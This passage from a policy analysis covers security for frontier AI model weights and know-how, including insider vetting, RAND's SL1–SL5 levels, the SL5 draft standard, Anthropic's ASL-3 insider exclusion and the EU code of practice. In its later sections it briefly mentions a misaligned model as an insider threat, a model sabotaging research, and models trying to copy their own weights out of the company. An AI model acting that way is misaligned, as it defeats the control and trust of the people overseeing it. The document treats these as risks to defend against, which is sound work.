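Employment law makes vetting harder in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. When an employer hires an outside firm to look into a person's background, the state's law on investigative consumer reports requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate.

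Just Security proposes two remedies. Federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the company only a recommendation, which a June 2026 presidential memorandum seems to allow for, or Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Both would solve the company's problem but weaken the candidate's protections. The right to a copy lets people correct mistakes, such as a confusion between two people with the same name. A secret recommendation removes that chance, and the candidate may never learn why they lost the offer. An appeal to a reviewer who can see the whole file would restore some ability to correct mistakes.

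Nationality is the most contentious part of protecting against insiders. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan a Saudi one, and some officials have considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether. Two prosecutions are almost no evidence of how risk varies by nationality, partly because prosecutors look hardest for foreign spies. A ban would also shut out many skilled researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Something like this ban took effect briefly under the June 2026 export order, when Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees from two models.

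The article's alternative is to judge conduct and contacts. US arms-export rules already take this approach for certain transfers, where a company screens employees for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. This is much fairer than a rule about passports, but the burden still falls mainly on immigrants. An engineer whose parents live in Shanghai will travel there and phone often, which an engineer from Ohio probably won't do. This uneven burden is a strong reason to limit the deeper review to the few posts that need it.

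Even careful vetting leaves a legal problem, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Some Chinese researchers would need individual licenses, and the arms-export rules set a policy of refusing such licenses. Just Security expects companies to keep these employees away from certain weapons-related tests while leaving them general access to models.

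### Reporting a danger and leaking a secret

An employee collecting proof that a model is dangerous can look much like a spy to monitoring software, because both may open files outside their own project, save copies and contact strangers. If staff expect the security team to treat them as suspects, some will stay quiet about dangerous models, an unlocked server or a colleague's odd behavior. Monitoring that frightens staff can therefore reduce the reporting that the security program depends on.

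US law already draws part of the line. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not protect someone who posts the same document online. The distinction depends on who receives the information and why, which is a better test than whether the information was confidential.

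But a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. California law has since given some protection to staff who report catastrophic dangers.

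The conflict is mostly avoidable for weights. A person warning that a model gave dangerous help can name the test, the date and the people who saw the result, and an official with the right powers can then demand the records. Copying the weights would add nothing to the warning. The conflict is harder to avoid for know-how, because explaining why a training method is dangerous may reveal the method. The recipient matters most in such cases, and a regulator that wants these reports needs staff who can receive and store secrets safely.

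Companies can also separate the two functions internally. The people who look for leaks should have no access to the reporting channel's messages or logs, and someone outside the security team should review any discipline against an employee who has recently raised a concern. A protected report should not excuse an unrelated theft, so the reviewer would still have to ask what the person took and where it went. These arrangements cost little compared with an isolated data center, but employees have to trust them, and a company that has punished even one honest critic will find it difficult to earn that trust.

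## What do the proposed security levels ask of an organization?

An insider threat program is one of many measures a company can take to protect its models. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights organizes these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to one of five grades of attacker. Company safety policies and the EU code of practice have since referred to this scale, so it matters what a company would have to do to reach a given level.

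### How RAND built the scale

The researchers began by collecting ways to steal weights. They arrived at 38, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the access control system
- going around that system
- attacks particular to AI
- intercepting data or reaching isolated networks
- physical entry
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, deceiving or coercing people

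RAND included most methods on the list because they had been used in real attacks. It included a few because experts thought they were likely to emerge or testified to cases that never became public. Only one of the nine categories is specific to AI. The other eight could also be used to steal a bank's customer records, and most of them involve the company as a whole. RAND also warned that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so excellent software is little help if a supplier's technician can walk out with a drive.

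The grades of attacker depend on people, time and money. The lowest grade is one person with limited skills, a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions for their 2026 report on know-how.

Experts then scored how feasible it was for each grade of attacker to use each attack method against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For example, if a method scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 across the five grades, the weakest attacker who could realistically use it would be in the fourth grade, so measures against it would belong at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for the first three grades but feasible for at least one of the two state-backed grades. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of measures in further rounds with experts,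 because measures interact and a company needs some overlap in case one fails.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists a few of the measures each level adds, sorted into firm-wide and model-specific controls.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Firm-wide measures | Measures possible for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step login; basic security training for new staff | Encrypted weights; a log of who opened them |
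| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Fake phishing attempts on staff; prompt software updates | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | An insider threat program; background checks on all employees | At most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| SL4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Vetting of investors; a security team with a veto over product decisions | A hardware limit on how much data can leave |
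| SL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Bodyguards for senior officials; software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | Weights on a network with no outside connection |

RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and called them one of the biggest risks remaining at that level. A company at SL2 might be well protected against a hacker who tries many targets at once and still be badly exposed to the administrator in the opening case.

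RAND places insiders at SL3 alongside crime syndicates because it judged that protecting against either takes a similar investment. The measures for the two threats overlap only partly, and SL3 includes both sets, so a company worried mainly about its own staff would also find measures there for keeping out professional hackers.

### The model sets the level, and the company has to reach it

A company chooses a security level based on the model it is protecting. RAND suggested that in future the measures could depend on each model's assessed risk, and that potentially risky models could get them by default until someone assesses them. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon would justify a higher level than one that can only write advertising copy.

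To reach a given security level, a company has to change how it operates. RAND's overview tables list 164 measures across the five levels. Of these, 52 come under weight security and 7 concern attacks made through the model's inputs and outputs. The other 105, nearly two-thirds, deal with networks, staff, suppliers, testing, incident response and company policy.

This count is only a rough guide, because a screen lock and an isolated network each count as one measure, and some measures listed under weight security, such as guards, may protect a whole building. The mix also shifts at the top level, SL5, where 11 of the 17 added measures concern the weights or the model. But to reach SL5, a company also needs everything from SL1 to SL4.

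Some requirements are about who has power in the company. At SL4, the security team must be able to veto changes to networks, products and the work environment, even commercially important ones, and the company must consistently put security ahead of speed. It would be hard to run a company this way for only one of its models.

The requirement for independent layers of defense also applies to the organization. RAND calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. If the layers are independent and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through any one of them (again an invented figure), the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 100 with two layers, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 100 million with eight.

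Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker takes over an administrator account that can switch off every layer. With *n* layers, the chance of theft becomes

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.1^*n*).

The risk is 1.99% with two layers, 1.01% with four and 1.00% with eight. The last four layers barely lower it because nearly all the remaining risk comes through the shared account. Layers that share such an account do not meet RAND's definition of independence. To meet it, the company has to divide up its administrators and login systems, which usually serve all its models.

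A company can test a new model in weeks, but RAND expected some of the SL5 work to take years. It therefore advised companies that need to move up several levels quickly to start the slow work while they are still finishing the lower levels. The same delay would limit a regulator who made a model's approval depend on a security level. If tests showed that a model needed SL4 and the company was at SL2, the regulator could refuse approval or wait, but the company could not reach SL4 by the launch date. The condition would help mostly if the developer expected it and prepared before the model existed.

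### Know-how has no single location

The 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a companion scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the nine categories and lists 44 methods of theft. Six are specific to insights, including drawing an employee out in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former staff. The evidence is again mostly expert judgment. Twenty specialists took part, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

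Insights are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. The rival could also apply those methods to every later model, if it had the chips, data and engineers.

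A company can list the places where a model's weights are stored and reduce their number, but a training method may exist in code on several laptops, a design document, chat messages, slides for executives and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match particular measures to particular kinds of insight, because a company that locked up the code could still lose the method through the document or a conversation. Even an insight as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A company's own coding assistant, if it has access to the whole codebase, might also show an engineer a method from a project that the engineer has no permission to see.

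The five insight levels correspond to the same five grades of attacker. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, an insider threat program and divided networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the top two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, and then adds the measures for insights. The two levels need not match. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

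An approval for one model is hard to apply to training methods. A regulator can find out where the approved model's weights are, but the methods used to train it may be spread across the research department, including among people who never worked on that model. Some of the company's methods are older than the model, and the company will probably use them again in the next one. Others don't belong to any model yet. A condition of approval could still require the company to protect the methods behind the approved model. But the company would have to protect them wherever they are, so the condition would in effect be a duty on the firm.

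An approval process can also spread the secrets it is supposed to protect. The registry that Toner and Fist sketched would hold key facts about each model's architecture and training data. Some of those facts could be secrets, so the government would have to guard its copies too.

### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues have gone furthest in turning one of the levels into detailed requirements. They wrote their draft SL5 standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. In a talk that May, Thiergart said the group had around 40 people, but by the time of the draft its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the main products as a draft standard and a roadmap for reaching equivalent security. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's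 deputy security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse it.

The draft is an overlay on the US control catalog, NIST SP 800-53. The catalog leaves many blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them for a particular use and adds instructions. For example, under the catalog, organizations screen people before giving them access and rescreen them at intervals they choose. Thiergart and colleagues set those intervals, from every 18 months for the least sensitive posts to every 13 months for the most sensitive. They also add a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

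The March 2026 version has 43 controls in 10 families, according to Thiergart and colleagues' website, and they updated it in June. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. NIST is preparing its own AI overlays. In a draft outline for systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumes that the organization already has security policies and controls in place throughout, so even an overlay for a single AI system depends on organization-wide security.

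Thiergart and colleagues prioritize the things that take years to prepare. They want developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Three kinds of preparation must start before that decision.

Companies would build secure zones to a version of the US standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier, shielded to keep radio signals from escaping. The zones would have no windows unless a safety code required them. Everyone would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops a second person from slipping in behind the first. Designing a building this way is much cheaper than converting one later.

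Hardware takes as long, because developers have to request security features before chipmakers finalize a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues point to gaps in current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, some protections depend on the server's main processor, so the AI chip cannot defend its memory by itself. Commercial chipmakers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

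The **workforce** requirements may be the hardest to meet. The draft has five sensitivity levels for staff, with more obligations at each. People at the third level report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only people at the fifth level may enter a secure zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every access point to the secure network must be inside such a zone, so a researcher at the fourth level would need an escort to use it. A company would therefore have to vet many people to the highest standard or have much of its research staff work under escort.

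Like RAND's scale, the draft combines a choice about which models to cover with changes to the company. The company sets capability thresholds, and a model that passes them becomes a "covered model." But the buildings, chip contracts and vetted staff have to be ready before that happens, and the company would use them for later models too.

The paper's main example is a developer that has almost fully automated its AI research. The paper expects such a company to get a growing share of its best models' value from internal use rather than from selling access. The model that most needs SL5 might then never come up for release approval.

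### Where do developers stand now?

Published estimates of companies' current security are vague. RAND says many of the experts it interviewed for its 2024 report understood that organizations had already implemented many of the report's measures, especially at the lower levels. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for know-how. *Closing the AI Security Gap* is more critical, arguing that frontier companies' security does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models they use internally. All three descriptions would fit a company at SL2 or one close to SL4.

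Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic rule out the highest level, SL5, because neither company had the completely isolated storage it requires. In August 2026, OpenAI was still moving work on its Astra model into stricter environments, and in October, Anthropic was testing prototypes of isolated environments.

Incidents are weaker evidence of a company's security. SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. Contractors used Anthropic's restricted models without permission, which suggests a gap in meeting that requirement, although they took no weights. The recorder at OpenAI could indicate weak security, because somebody got it into the room, or good security, because staff then found it.

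A single overall level can also hide differences between a company's protections, so a regulator would learn more from the separate results. A company might have SL4 guards, SL3 monitoring and SL2 checks on suppliers. Because the levels are cumulative, its overall level is SL2, and fixing the supplier checks would probably improve its security more than better guards would.

### Objections to the scale

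One objection to security levels is that they reward a company for completing a list, whether or not the result is secure. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's particular needs, and it called its own benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime."

That caution is necessary because the figures are judgment calls, and an inspector who enforced them literally would get some odd results. The suggested security team for SL3 is two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about 100 people or more. At a company with 5,000 employees, the SL3 figure is already 250, so the SL4 figure adds nothing. RAND's SL3 list also includes extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights, while Thiergart and colleagues allow 13 months between screenings at SL5, though with intensive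 monitoring in between.

RAND can reply that it defines each level by the attacker it stops, and that its lists include tests. At SL3, an elite outside team tries to break in, with access to the system's design and an employee's credentials. At SL4, a program inside the protected setup keeps trying to send data out. The company fails if either attempt succeeds, even if its paperwork is complete.

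This works well up to SL3 and perhaps SL4. But nobody can hire 1,000 specialists with a $1 billion budget for a rehearsal, so an SL5 rating would have to rest on partial tests, lists and opinion. RAND concedes this in its definition of SL5, which covers a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

The experts also disagreed most about the highest levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make much of SL4 and SL5 a waste of money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, in which case SL5 offers false comfort. A rule that requires SL2 or SL3 therefore has much stronger expert support than one that requires SL5.

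A related objection is that SL5 may be out of reach. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model, or whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between two secure sites against state attackers. They count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat, but their first version has no measures aimed specifically at it.

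Supporters reply that these are reasons to start sooner. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The program would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give government and industry the option of SL5 if they need it. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

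There is a good case for aiming for SL5 even if it proves impossible to reach. By RAND's definitions, the most capable states carry out only a handful of top-priority operations, but can run operations of the fourth grade more than 100 times a year. A company that aimed for SL5 but only reached SL4 would probably still stop most of these more common attacks.

How much the security levels would slow research is the least certain part. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to slow work or hinder collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very effective and others useless and very disruptive.

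Good design can reduce these burdens. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends let a company restrict access to the weights without stopping the work. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models run research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, where code does not need full human review before it runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply when a company protects know-how, because the restrictions limit how people talk, travel and share documents.

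Expert interviews are unlikely to settle how much a higher security level would reduce productivity. If Anthropic published a productivity figure from its isolated prototypes, regulators would have firmer evidence to weigh against the benefits of that level.

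## How have AI companies tied security to model capabilities?

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but no company has to adopt them. Since 2023 the leading developers have written their own policies, called safety frameworks, on when they must provide stronger protection. In most of these frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and strengthens its safeguards when a model has or might have it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

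### A threshold for the model, a standard for the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on May 14, 2025, spelled the design out in detail. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One half of ASL-3 dealt with misuse by customers and the other with theft of the weights. (Anthropic's levels are its own, and ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3.)

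When a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested, Anthropic had to show that the new model was still well below the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide within about a month.

The policy also covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 security before the company was ready. Anthropic could store the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network that met the standard. If no such stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Training could then continue even if the safeguards for customers were unfinished. Anthropic therefore had to meet the security standard to have such a model at all, even if it never sold it, whereas a release approval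 would cover only the model's release.

A model triggered the standard, but most of the requirements applied to the company. Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," and to show this it needed trustworthy suppliers, patched devices, monitoring, outside audits and roughly 5–10% of its employees in security work. The staffing requirement could only apply to the company as a whole. When Anthropic first applied the standard, it reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

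OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. A system with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a system with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An individual system's capability triggers the security controls, but the controls themselves, such as access management and audits, mostly apply across the company. In August 2026, for example, a finding about one model, Astra, led OpenAI to harden the environments in which its researchers work.

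Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, ties its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the framework's weapons threshold does not by itself call for protection against a disloyal employee.

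### Seven months of preparation

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a company raising its security because of a model. The first public step came in October 2024, when Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned, which is still in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The list included clearance levels for staff, a structured insider threat program, fake weights files to lure intruders, and office sweeps for listening devices. Many of these controls were already in place.

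In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under the older standard, ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. After the launch it decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next top model without waiting for that model's test results. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected the first attempt to need fixing.

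That next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched on May 22, 2025. The tests did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but they could not rule it out, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not approach the threshold and so did not formally need ASL-3, but the firm-wide controls protected it too.

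About seven months passed between the published list and the activation, and the work was still unfinished. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The whole job probably took longer than seven months, because some of the controls were older than the list.

If testing took one month and security work took seven, a company that waited for test results before starting the security work would hold the finished weights for about eight months without meeting its own security standard, unless it isolated or deleted them. Isolation could shorten this gap only if the company had already built an isolated network.

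### Which insiders did the standard cover?

Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning unusually skilled employees who work for a foreign government, willingly or not. The new text excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider."

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access, not skill. A footnote in the May 2025 policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are "basic." The administrator in the opening case would count as sophisticated however clumsy the theft was, so the standard would not cover that theft, though it would cover a recruiter's attempt to break into the same systems.

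Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog of its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the company's analysis, the danger behind the weapons threshold was that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic judged that a prompting trick that anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. A separate threshold, for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, also required ASL-3 security. For that threshold, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

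Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, or how many employees could request access to one. If most researchers could, the exclusion covered a large part of the technical staff. The exclusion was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise, still in the standard, to protect against organized cybercrime groups. Such groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and if that employee is a sophisticated insider, the thief has the same access as a person the company no longer promises to stop.

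The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had breached its own policy just before the change, because the defenses ready in May might have met the new standard but not the old one. There are innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up, and nobody outside the company could tell whether there had been a breach.

Critics also asked whether senior people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models could take the weights. Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 protections applied in the cloud too, and that the May change had put this scenario out of scope. On that reading, "insider" seems to include some people who work for other firms.

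Anthropic's reasoning is fairly good on the likelihood of theft and weaker on its consequences. A few dozen trusted people are less likely to release a dangerous model than thousands of strangers are to find a prompting trick that gets around its safeguards. But a trick works only until the company blocks it, while a stolen copy that reaches the internet stays there, as Meta's leaked model did in 2023. One employee could therefore give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, the outcome the threshold was meant to prevent. The standard also had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, and those models would be more attractive to thieves than Opus 4.

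The excluded employees still faced a control, because Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to weights applies mainly to people who can request that access. But the exclusion removed the company's duty to show that its controls would stop these employees. If a regulator made ASL-3 a condition of approval, a company could meet the condition in full and still lose its weights to an administrator.

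### From commitments to recommendations

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, which it has revised several times since. The version of July 8, 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes this split to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on.

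The effect on security depends on how capable the model is. The two versions' thresholds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to compare.

| What the model can do | Security required in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in July 2026 | Its recommendation to the industry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
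| Give expert-level help with more advanced weapons | Expected to be ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the most access |

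The bottom row changed the most. In 2025 Anthropic had said that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically would require security against state-level thieves. In 2026 that became advice to the industry, and the company's own plan became a set of projects. The advice on insiders is that a developer should restrict even its chief executive and its most privileged engineers, so that none of them could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to log its AI development comprehensively and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by people or by other AI systems. The plan addresses powerful insiders again, but Anthropic promises only to watch for misuse by them, without promising to prevent it.

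Critics saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases," because it promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the rewrite on the grounds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

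The criticism is about half right on security. Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 is unconditional and names protections that already exist, so an employee or auditor could notice if the company dropped them. Very little binds Anthropic to go beyond ASL-3. But the old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the company had never written down what ASL-4 security involved.

Anthropic also changed its pause rule. Under the 2025 policy, if a model lacked the required security, training of comparable or stronger models stopped automatically. Anthropic now commits to delay only for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

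Anthropic's new policy suits firm-wide security better than the old one in one respect. Under the old policy, a model's test results prompted the paperwork. Now Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. A regular report on all these models is a more natural place to describe a shared login system or an insider threat program, and it can cover a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Outside checks remain limited, because the third party that reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work.

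The reports pose a security risk because a frank account of a company's defenses could help a thief. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the full text to all regularly cleared staff and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, citing highly sensitive material and the company's growth. Other cleared staff get a version with minimal cuts.

### A delay before the model existed

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says the main purpose is to better protect the new model's weights and improve alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident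 or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

The delay reverses the order of events in the 2025 policy, under which Anthropic would measure a model's abilities during training and stop if they reached those of a model that needed better security. In November 2026, Anthropic held back training before it had a new model to measure, because it judged that its security was not good enough for the model it expected to build. Delaying training protects the weights from the first saved copy onward, which testing a finished model cannot do.

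The six-week delay was also a setback for Anthropic, and it affected work across the company. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to other projects, including alignment.

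A six-week delay is long enough to finish security work already under way, such as closing exceptions to existing controls or moving a training job into an environment that is nearly ready, but far too short to design a shielded building or wait for a new chip. Anthropic's isolated networks were still prototypes in October. Amodei's announcement did not set a security level that Anthropic must reach before training starts, so outsiders will have no way to tell in January whether the delay was long enough.

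Amodei wants the law to do something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation built on five principles, including risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators placed inside companies. One proposal would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Blocking deployment is straightforward because officials can test the model first. To block training on the same basis, they would have to act on a forecast of the model's capabilities or stop a run partway through, when copies of the weights already exist. They could, however, inspect the developer's own security before training begins.

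## How does the EU code of practice turn firm-wide security into duties about a model?

EU law, and not only company policy, now determines how well companies must guard their most capable models. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and for their physical infrastructure. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, the model is the trigger for a duty that the company must carry out.

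The word "adequate" is too vague for an engineer to build to. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, finished in July 2025 after a process with nearly 1,000 participants, as Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter on safety and security, which contains ten commitments, the sixth of which covers security.

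### A code, not an approval

Signing the code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are carrying it out. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with Article 55, although following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

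A developer can launch a model without the AI Office's approval. It judges for itself whether the model's risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if it decides that they are. It gives the office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version has to justify the decision to proceed but does not have to list the security measures, so the office might first read about those three weeks after the launch.

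The office's power comes afterwards, when it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that neglects the code's security duties therefore risks losing a product, much as it would if it broke a condition of a model approval. The code is thus a useful test of whether a rule about models can express a firm's duties.

### The Security Goal

Under Commitment 6, developers promise enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release acceptable. Measure 6.1 requires each developer to set a Security Goal, which states which attackers its security is meant to stop. Measure 6.2 requires the developer to put in place security measures that meet that goal, including those listed in an appendix. The goal must take account of what the developer's models can do now and what it expects them to do later, so it already covers more than any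 one model.

Under the code, a developer's security goal must at least cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. The code's glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. RAND used the same figures, apart from the currency, for SL3, the level meant to stop such a team or an insider.

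The glossary's definition of insider threats covers hostile acts by senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and infiltrators, as well as accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. It makes no exception for the people with the most access. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, and a Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the code.

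The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum level of protection. The final text has no required level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of the guidance against which a developer might compare its measures.

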